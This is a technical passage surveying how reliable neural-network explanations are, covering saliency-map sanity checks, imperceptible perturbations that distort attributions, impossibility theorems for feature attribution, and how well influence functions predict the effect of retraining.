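An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using training data or a classifier. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Most people expect a classifier to use an animal's outline, so they may accept a picture of that outline as an explanation.

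To see how a network can act as an edge detector, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small one. It slides a single filter of three by three weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU to each result and adds everything up. The gradient for a pixel $p$ away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in B(p)} a_q \, w_{q-p}$$

where $B(p)$ is the block of nine positions centred on $p$, $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at position $q$ lets the signal through and 0 if it does not, and $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight that links the pixel to that position. Inside an area of uniform brightness, the filter produces the same result everywhere. The nine values of $a$ are then all 1 or all 0, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings. None of this requires trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues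 suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they do not prove it.

### Is it fair to reject guided backpropagation?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of these results to the choice of images. A standard digit image contains only a digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network's map may highlight it because the digit determines the label. The two maps would then agree even if the method worked perfectly. Many photographs in commonly used datasets also show a single object near the centre.

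They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were damaged. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair only as espresso. The network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate.

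On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but the examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights. They agree that nobody should debug a network with a method that ignores the weights, but they object that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods once researchers account for the task.

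Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which also scores badly on the test. One problem is that random noise gets an excellent score. One of Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures, the structural similarity index measure (SSIM), depends on how far two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so the test registers a large change between them. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

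The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether trained or random, and a faithful map should show the lake as unimportant before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this when they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that carry signals around a layer. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so the maps should have stayed similar too.

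Binder and colleagues also compared attributions with the effect of covering parts of a photograph with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation matched this effect substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one from weight randomisation. In the similar test by Selvaraju and colleagues, however, guided backpropagation had done worse than Grad-CAM.

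The outcome also varies with the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, to three networks that locate objects. They used 15 images to score how much the maps changed after randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on one detector, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on another, SSD. On the third, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored only 1. Guided backpropagation modifies the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 contains none, so it acts like the plain gradient there.

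These replies weaken the case for ranking methods by their scores, but the warning to users still holds. If a trained and a random network produce similar maps for the photographs someone cares about, the maps cannot help that person tell the networks apart, whatever the reason for the similarity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. Calling them necessary also needs some care, because a faithful map of the lake should not change completely in these tests.

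Researchers still use the weight test in modified forms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises layers from the top down but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random, so the lower layers don't always come last.

### Changing the photograph imperceptibly

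A saliency map that depends on the model's weights might still apply to only one photograph, and not to another that looks the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that people cannot see and that alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted label.

The researchers used 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. An algorithm adjusted each photograph in up to 300 small steps, without changing any colour value by more than a fixed limit, usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Depending on the attack, each step lowered the attributions of the most important pixels, moved the map's centre as far as possible, or concentrated the map in a chosen region. Where the network used ReLUs, the algorithm replaced them with a smooth approximation to calculate the steps, because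 the calculation needs curvature and a ReLU has none. The resulting photographs also distorted the original network's saliency maps.

The attacks succeeded against plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. In one photograph, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted the cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. Even without an attack, when 8 was randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel value, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 for all three methods.

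Explanations by training examples were also fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, and the model classified 97.5% of separate images correctly. For each of 200 test photographs, they calculated the training images' influence scores, then altered the photograph to lower the three highest. They needed only one step to alter each photograph, because the part of the formula that contains the inverse Hessian and the training gradient does not depend on the test photograph.

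With changes of at most 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the most influential images for a picture of a sunflower originally showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, they showed pink and red roses, even though the network was more confident than before that the picture showed a sunflower. Random changes affected these explanations much less than they affected saliency maps, reducing the rank correlation to about 0.8.

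The explanation lies in curvature, this time the curvature of the class score as the pixels change. If $\delta$ is the change to the photograph and $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, the gradient changes by about $H_x \delta$. For a single unit with score $S = g(w^{\top}x)$, the relative change in each pixel's gradient is

$$\frac{g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}\; w^{\top}\delta$$

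An attacker who may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ has the largest effect by shifting each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which makes $w^{\top}\delta$ equal to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, the sum $\sum_i |w_i|$ is the square root of the number of inputs. That is 28 for a 28 by 28 digit image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, so the same imperceptible change to each pixel changes the output about 14 times as much for the photograph.

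In this one-unit model, all the gradients change by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking, and the score also changes. A deep network combines many units that respond to different changes in the input. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most changes the explanation is often nearly at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction.

The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both photographs, and the maps differ because that sensitivity differs so much between them. But a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy needs it to hold for more than one exact set of pixel values.

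The settings of a method can have a similar effect. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that many attribution methods are highly sensitive to settings that researchers choose by hand or at random, and that sometimes changing only the random seed changes the explanation. Averaging scores over a whole dataset hid this sensitivity. Explanations were more stable for classifiers trained to ignore small changes to pixels. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to produce consistent maps for a photograph and its mirror image, which slightly lowers their accuracy. Stability alone does not make a map faithful, though, since an edge detector's output would also be consistent under mirroring.

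### A shift that the network cancels out

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* asks the opposite question, whether a map stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Its two digit classifiers, for pixel values from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0, differ only in the constants of the first layer, which exactly cancel the shift $m$ in the input:

$$w^{\top}x + b = w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m)$$

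A unit with one input, a weight of 2 and a constant of 1 outputs 2 for a pixel value of 0.5. If the encoding lowers every pixel value by 1, this value becomes −0.5, and raising the constant to 3 keeps the output at 2. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1.

Integrated Gradients gives the same two answers if its baseline is fixed at zero, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. If the baseline is instead the darkest value in the dataset, it shifts with the encoding, and both attributions are 1. But this works only when every pixel shifts by the same amount. When a checkerboard pattern was added to every image and the constants were again adjusted to cancel it, the predictions stayed the same, but the checkerboard appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients, even with the black baseline.

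Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would have solved the problem, since Integrated Gradients depends on the difference between the photograph and the baseline, but the user would have to know about the pattern. Before comparing one map with another, a person needs to know how the software prepared the image and which baseline it used.

### What attributions that add up cannot tell

The earlier tests look for faults in particular methods or networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for a whole class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP scores each feature by its average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of the other features.

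Both methods have two properties. One is completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ and $f$ is the model. The baseline $\mu$ can be one image or a collection of images. For a collection, the formula uses the model's average output. The second property, *linearity*, applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

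For a model with a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at $x$ minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises with a slope of 2 to reach 3 at $x = 1.5$, and then falls with a slope of −2, so that it is 2 at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, the attribution at $x = 2$ is therefore +2. Integrated Gradients computes this by averaging a slope of 2 over three quarters of the path and −2 over the last quarter, which gives 1, and multiplying by the distance of 2. Yet raising $x$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output to 1.8.

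Two other functions show how little the attribution reveals:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution at 2 | If $x$ rises slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs at slope 2 until 1.5, then falls at slope −2 | 0 | 2 | +2 | output falls |
| Climbs at slope 1 throughout | 0 | 2 | +2 | output rises |
| Climbs from 2 to 3 until 1.5, then falls at slope −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | output falls |

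The first two functions have the same attribution at $x = 2$ but behave in opposite ways there. The first and third behave identically near $x = 2$ but have different attributions. So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not mean the feature has no effect.

The theorem extends this to any complete and linear method, given two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within some range around its current value, and the baseline at least sometimes falls outside that range. With a black baseline, this holds for any pixel that is clearly not black. Second, the class of models includes functions that behave in any specified way near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs are piecewise linear, and reasonably large ones meet this condition. Linear models do not, and their attributions do show how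 the output responds to the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the limit in terms of a test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours near $x$, such as "rising" and "falling". *Specificity* is the probability of correctly answering "rising" for the rising model on which the test does worst, and *sensitivity* is the same for "falling". The theorem shows that

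$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No way of using the attribution can guarantee a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to more than 1, a total the user can reach while ignoring the attribution. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "falling" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The proof uses one rising and one falling model with the same attribution. If a user who sees that attribution answers "falling" with probability $\tau$, the answer is right with probability $\tau$ for the falling model and $1 - \tau$ for the rising one, which add up to 1.

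"No better than random guessing" thus refers to what can be guaranteed across all the models the assumptions allow. It does not imply that attributions are wrong half the time for real networks, since training may avoid the awkward cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. They prove that for simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

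They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on these questions in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near an example, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was comparable to guessing on the images.

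The image experiments tested individual pixels, but people usually look at regions, so the experiments don't show how well a map captures the effect of a whole patch. Class activation maps (CAMs) are also complete, but Zhou and colleagues' score is a linear function of the last feature maps, so a CAM correctly gives the effect of setting one cell of those maps to zero. The theorem matters when someone uses the map to predict the effect of changing the pixels under that cell.

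The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete and does not use a baseline. It depends only on how the model responds to an infinitesimal change at $x$. At $x = 2$ in the first function, the gradient is −2, which correctly predicts that a small increase in $x$ lowers the output. For larger changes, the gradient can also fail. At $x = 1.45$ it is 2, but raising $x$ to 1.65 passes the peak and lowers the output from 2.9 to 2.7.

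If a user knows which change matters, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making it and running the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, for example, the user can try many random values of that feature within a range $\delta$. This is reliable if the output cannot change faster than some rate $L$, because it then cannot hide a spike so narrow that the trials would probably miss it. The method never reports an effect that is absent, and it detects an effect of size $\epsilon$ after $n$ runs with probability

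$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% would take about 20,000 runs. The user also gets an answer only to the question they posed, whereas a saliency map appears to answer many at once.

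### When features carry the same information

Correlated features add another difficulty. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the training photographs. A network that uses only the first pixel and a network that uses only the second can make the same predictions on such photographs, and chance during training may decide which one emerges. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove how this affects rankings of features by their overall importance to a model.

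A ranking of features is *faithful* if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, and *stable* if retraining with a different random seed does not change it. It is *complete* if it decides every pair without ties, a sense of the word unrelated to whether attributions add up. When training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. In the example, a complete ranking must put one pixel first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both networks, but one network relies on the other pixel, so the ranking is not faithful to it. The computer program Lean has checked the proof.

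When two features are interchangeable, retraining the model reverses their order in the attribution ranking half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one of their examples, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. A bank that must tell applicants the main reason for a refusal might give a different reason after retraining the model on the same data. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties between features that the average cannot separate.

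Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually strongly correlated, so similar instability is likely. The theorem allows a saliency map to be faithful to one trained network, but it undermines the inference from "this network relies on this pixel" to "this pixel is what matters for recognising zebras", because another equally good network may rely on the pixel next to it.

### Tests on vision transformers and vision-language models

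Recent studies of transformers mostly test faithfulness by removing or restoring parts of the image. A *deletion* test removes patches in order of importance and records how fast the class probability falls. An *insertion* test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important patches first. A good map should produce a rapid fall in the deletion test and a rapid rise in the insertion test. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the curves of different networks are not directly comparable if some networks are generally more confident, so they rescale each curve first.

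*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) uses a version of this test for vision transformers. The test blacks out a photograph's 196 patches one at a time, once from the most important to the least and once in the reverse order. The score is the difference between the areas under the two probability curves. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relevance propagation scored 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38. Attention rollout, which traces attention between tokens through the layers, scored only 0.27. On another dataset, attention rollout scored 0.15, relevance propagation 0.40 and BiCAM 0.46. A map of where a transformer attends is therefore a poor guide to what affects its prediction.

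Removal tests have a weakness too, because a photograph with many blacked-out patches is unlike anything the network saw in training. A map may also score fairly well without describing the network being tested. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) scored several kinds of map by their effect on one transformer's predictions. Even maps computed for a separate model beat random maps on every measure and dataset, probably because different networks rely on many of the same regions. Randomising the weights is useful here because it checks whether a map depends on the particular network.

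In one test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, saliency maps were about as faithful when the answer was wrong as when it was right. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods on correctly and incorrectly answered questions from the MMStar benchmark, using an insertion test in which higher scores are better. No method's scores for the two groups differed by more than 0.03, and three of the eight methods did slightly better on the incorrect answers. The paper's own method scored 0.603 for correct answers and 0.591 for incorrect ones.

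## Do influence scores predict what happens when an example is removed?

Koh and Liang compared influence scores with the results of retraining a neural network with only 2,616 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made the same comparison on networks of up to 25.5 million parameters and found much worse agreement in most of the larger ones. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the problem lies in the scores or in the comparison.

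### Tests on networks of increasing size

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers of three species. A network for this task is small enough that its Hessian can be calculated exactly. They chose the test flower with the highest loss, took the top sixth of the training flowers by influence score, and compared those scores with the results of removing each flower and retraining. Like Koh and Liang, they continued training from the existing parameters.

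The scores predicted the retraining results much better with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters that researchers often add to the training loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without the penalty, the loss was flat in some directions, so the Hessian had no inverse until Basu and colleagues added damping. Damping and weight decay both add curvature in every direction, but damping changes only the formula, while weight decay is part of the training loss and so also affects the retrained network.

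The correlation also fell as the network grew. It dropped from 0.82 to 0.56 when the number of units in a layer rose from 8 to 50, and it was considerably lower in a network eight layers deep than in shallow ones.

For the next test, Basu and colleagues used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

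| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear. Weight decay did not always help. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18 reached 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

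Even within the small MNIST network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images from the 30th percentile of influence instead of the top. Koh and Liang had tested only the most influential images, so the close match they found does not extend to the rest of the ranking.

### Curvature and the inverse Hessian

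Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the curvature of the loss. On Iris, as networks got deeper, the maximum curvature rose and the formula predicted less accurately how far the parameters would move. Increasing the weight decay of a deeper network from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

The formula uses only the curvature at the trained parameters, so errors arise when the curvature changes between those parameters and the retrained ones. High curvature alone isn't a problem, because the formula divides by it. The Iris results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because weight decay also changes the trained network in other ways.

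Another possible cause is the stochastic estimate that replaces the exact inverse Hessian in large networks. Basu and colleagues compared the two on Iris and found that the estimate lowered the correlation only slightly, though by more in deeper networks. The estimate therefore explains little of the decline on Iris, but it could matter more in networks where the exact inverse Hessian can't be calculated.

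### When retraining is too noisy to be a standard

The largest test used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues picked two test photographs at random, a kit fox and a Gila monster. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training photographs one at a time and trained for two more *epochs*, or passes through the training set. The correlations between the influence scores and the results were below 0.15. The most influential photographs for the kit fox included a red wolf and a dingo, but also an iguana and an elephant.

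Basu and colleagues then trained the network for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test photograph and rose by 0.066 on the other. The fall must have been for the kit fox, because the Gila monster's loss was only 0.081 to begin with. Extra training alone therefore removed about a quarter of the kit fox's initial loss of 2.634. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million is likely to have a far smaller effect, so the low correlations do not show whether the scores were wrong.

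Averaging over repeated training runs would reduce the random variation, but the number of runs needed can be impractical. Suppose the loss on a test photograph varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example changes it by 0.001. It would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to the size of the effect.

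Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starting parameters. Neither the network's width nor its depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation, so they suspect that the decline Basu and colleagues saw was due to chance.

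However, Epifano and colleagues did not repeat the experiment exactly. They retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for that layer's parameters. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression, for which influence functions work well however deep the network is. They also removed the training flowers with the highest loss, not the highest influence. Their result weakens the evidence from Iris, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they too found that the correlation fell sharply in larger networks.

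Epifano and colleagues also criticise the use of rank correlation, which ignores the size of the effects. In their example, an Iris network and an MNIST network both had a correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value, but the predicted changes followed the actual ones only for Iris. During retraining, the Iris network's test loss settled smoothly, while the MNIST network's jumped around. They take the jumps as a sign that the MNIST network had left the minimum at which they had calculated the scores.

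They conclude that there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. But if the procedure is too flawed to show that the scores are wrong, a high correlation from it is also weak evidence that they are right.

### Five differences between an influence score and retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied to Basu and colleagues by separating the mismatch into five parts. They call the first three "gaps", because these come from comparing the scores with the wrong quantity, and the last two "errors".

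The *warm-start gap* is the difference between training a new network from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters. The two can reach different parameters if the loss has more than one minimum. Suppose a model outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Training it with squared loss on an input of (1, 0) with target 2 and an input of (0, 1) with target 3 gives weights of 2 and 3.

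If we remove the second example and continue training, nothing changes, because the model already fits the first example perfectly. If we instead retrain from zero without the second example, that example's weight stays at zero, and the model outputs 0 for (0, 1) instead of 3. The influence function matches the result of continued training. It gives the second example a score of zero because the gradient is zero for any example the model fits perfectly, even though the model learned the output 3 from the second example alone.

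The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the curvature has the same effect as retraining with a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stops before reaching a minimum. Suppose a model with one parameter learns the mean of 1,000 numbers. The mean is 4, one of the numbers is 10, and training stops when the parameter is 3. If we delete the 10 and continue training until the model converges, the parameter rises by 0.994, to 3.994. It would have risen to 4 with the 10 included, so the deletion contributes only −0.006 to that change. The influence function gives −0.007, which is close to the effect of the deletion but far from the total change. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect, because the effect of training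 for longer is a nuisance.

The *linearisation error* comes from treating the response to a removal as linear. The *solver error* comes from approximating the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by removing 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and retraining each network in several ways, each adding one more of the differences. They then computed the average distance between the outputs of successive versions on the training set. The table shows the results for three of their networks. The figures are comparable only within a column, because the networks have different kinds of output.

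| Source of mismatch | AlexNet on MNIST | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 13.403 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity gap | 0.001 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.118 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
| Linearisation error | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver error | 0.013 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for most of the discrepancy overall, although the proximity gap is tiny in some networks, including AlexNet on MNIST. The two errors are negligible for both image classifiers and noticeable in the language model, but still much smaller there than the gaps. All three gaps and both errors are close to zero for logistic regression, which explains why Koh and Liang's scores matched retraining so well on that model.

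Bae and colleagues also varied the width and depth of a network trained on MNIST. The linearisation error shrank as the network became wider, and depth had no strong relationship with any of the five parts. This is further evidence that depth itself does not cause the decline, although they measured the distance between outputs rather than rank correlation.

### The proximal Bregman response function

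If influence scores do not estimate the result of retraining, what do they estimate? Bae and colleagues define a different way of removing an example, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Starting from the trained network, it stops rewarding the network for a low loss on the chosen example, while keeping the predictions on the training set and the parameters close to what they were. With $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, the new parameters are

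$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 \right\}$$

The middle term removes the example $z$, and the last term is the penalty that corresponds to damping. The first term uses the *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far each prediction has moved:

$$D_i(\theta, \theta^s) = \ell_i(y_i) - \ell_i(y_i^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y_i^s)^{\top}(y_i - y_i^s)$$

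Here $y_i$ is the network's output for training example $i$ with parameters $\theta$, $y_i^s$ is its output with the trained parameters, and $\ell_i$ is the loss as a function of the output. For squared loss, $(y - t)^2/2$ with target $t$, the target cancels and the divergence is $(y_i - y_i^s)^2/2$. Minimizing it therefore pulls the network's outputs toward its own earlier outputs instead of the correct answers, so the original training does not continue.

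In the example with 1,000 numbers and no damping, the PBRF moves the parameter from 3 to about 2.993, which matches the influence function's predicted change of −0.007.

The match follows from the definition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, show how to derive the influence score as the first-order effect of this objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^s)^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^s)$$

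The *Gauss–Newton matrix* $G$ replaces the Hessian. It combines the curvature of the loss with the slopes of the network's outputs but leaves out the outputs' curvature. For common losses, its curvature is never negative, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. The derivation doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

Bae and colleagues then compared influence scores with three kinds of removal on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the rank correlations for the change in test loss.

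| Network | Training from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The removed examples were chosen at random, so most of the effects are small, which makes this a harder test than removing the most influential examples. With so few removals, the individual correlations are also imprecise. The scores still matched the PBRF much better than they matched either form of retraining in all four networks.

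### What the reply rescues

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile and that they accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF. Their experiments support this for the networks they tested. But the influence score is by construction a first-order approximation to the PBRF, so a close match shows that the approximation works without showing that the PBRF is what a user wants to know.

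Influence scores are good enough for some purposes, such as finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images in a small MNIST dataset, then ranked all the images by each one's estimated effect on its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF included over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. Someone checking labels can use such a ranking to decide which images to check first without knowing what a retrained network would do.

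A user might ask whether a network would still recognise a zebra if a particular photograph had never been in the training set, or how a model would have turned out without one person's data. Both questions are about training from scratch without those examples. For the four networks in the table, influence scores were almost unrelated to the results of such retraining. A score can be accurate for the PBRF and still mislead someone asking either question.

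Influence scores predict the effect of removal better in an intermediate test. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of longer training. On four datasets, the rank correlation between this difference and the influence scores was between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with between −0.14 and 0.57 when they continued training only without the example. The scores therefore contain information about the effect of removing an example from an existing network, but a single retraining run can hide it.

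The choice of damping also affects what the scores mean. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. With very strong damping, the parameters hardly move, so the first-order estimate becomes almost exact. The formula then reduces to the product of the two gradients divided by $\lambda$, without the inverse curvature. Better agreement with the PBRF therefore doesn't always make the scores more useful.

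Barez and colleagues still present the PBRF as the way to define influence without the original derivation's unrealistic assumptions. They also list variation between training runs as an unsolved problem. The PBRF avoids this variation by describing a single trained network, so its results may not hold for another network trained on the same data.

### Why the effects of a group do not add up

Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples to get a more reliable standard, because a larger effect is easier to distinguish from noise. A group's influence score is usually the sum of its members' scores, but this first-order formula is less accurate for groups because removing a group is a bigger change than removing one example. In preliminary tests on a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, they found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 between the summed scores and the results of retraining.

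Even when computed exactly, the effects of removing examples one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a model learns the mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, which is 5.2, with the squared loss above. Its loss on a test example of 10 is 11.52.

| Change in test loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two 10s' influence scores | 9.22 |
| Sum of the true effects of removing each 10 alone | 12.96 |
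| True effect of removing both | 20.48 |

If we remove only one 10, the other still pulls the mean up, but removing both lowers the mean to 2. The summed influence scores are lower still because, as in the earlier example with four numbers, the Hessian includes the removed examples and the formula treats the test loss as a straight line.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, account for the curve in the test loss. If $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$ is the shift due to example $i$ before division by $n$, and $H_{\text{test}}$ is the Hessian of the test loss, their estimate for a group $S$ is

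$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2} \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} u_i^{\top} H_{\text{test}}\, u_j$$

The first part is the usual sum. The second has a term for every pair of examples, which is positive when the two shift the test loss in similar ways and negative when their effects oppose each other. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that the term is positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels, where similarity takes the curvature of the loss into account.

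In the example above, the pairwise terms raise the estimate from 9.22 to 11.06, still far below 20.48 because the shift in the parameter is too small. The leverage correction of Rubinstein and Hopkins enlarges the shift, but it handles each example separately, so it would still underestimate the joint shift for two copies of the same number.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimate with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9. In all six, it ranked the effects of groups substantially better than the usual sum did. They also used it to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where it did better than earlier methods on five of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, because influential examples tend to resemble one another. Similarly, the ten most influential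 photographs for a prediction may be near-copies, in which case a user learns little more from all ten than from one.

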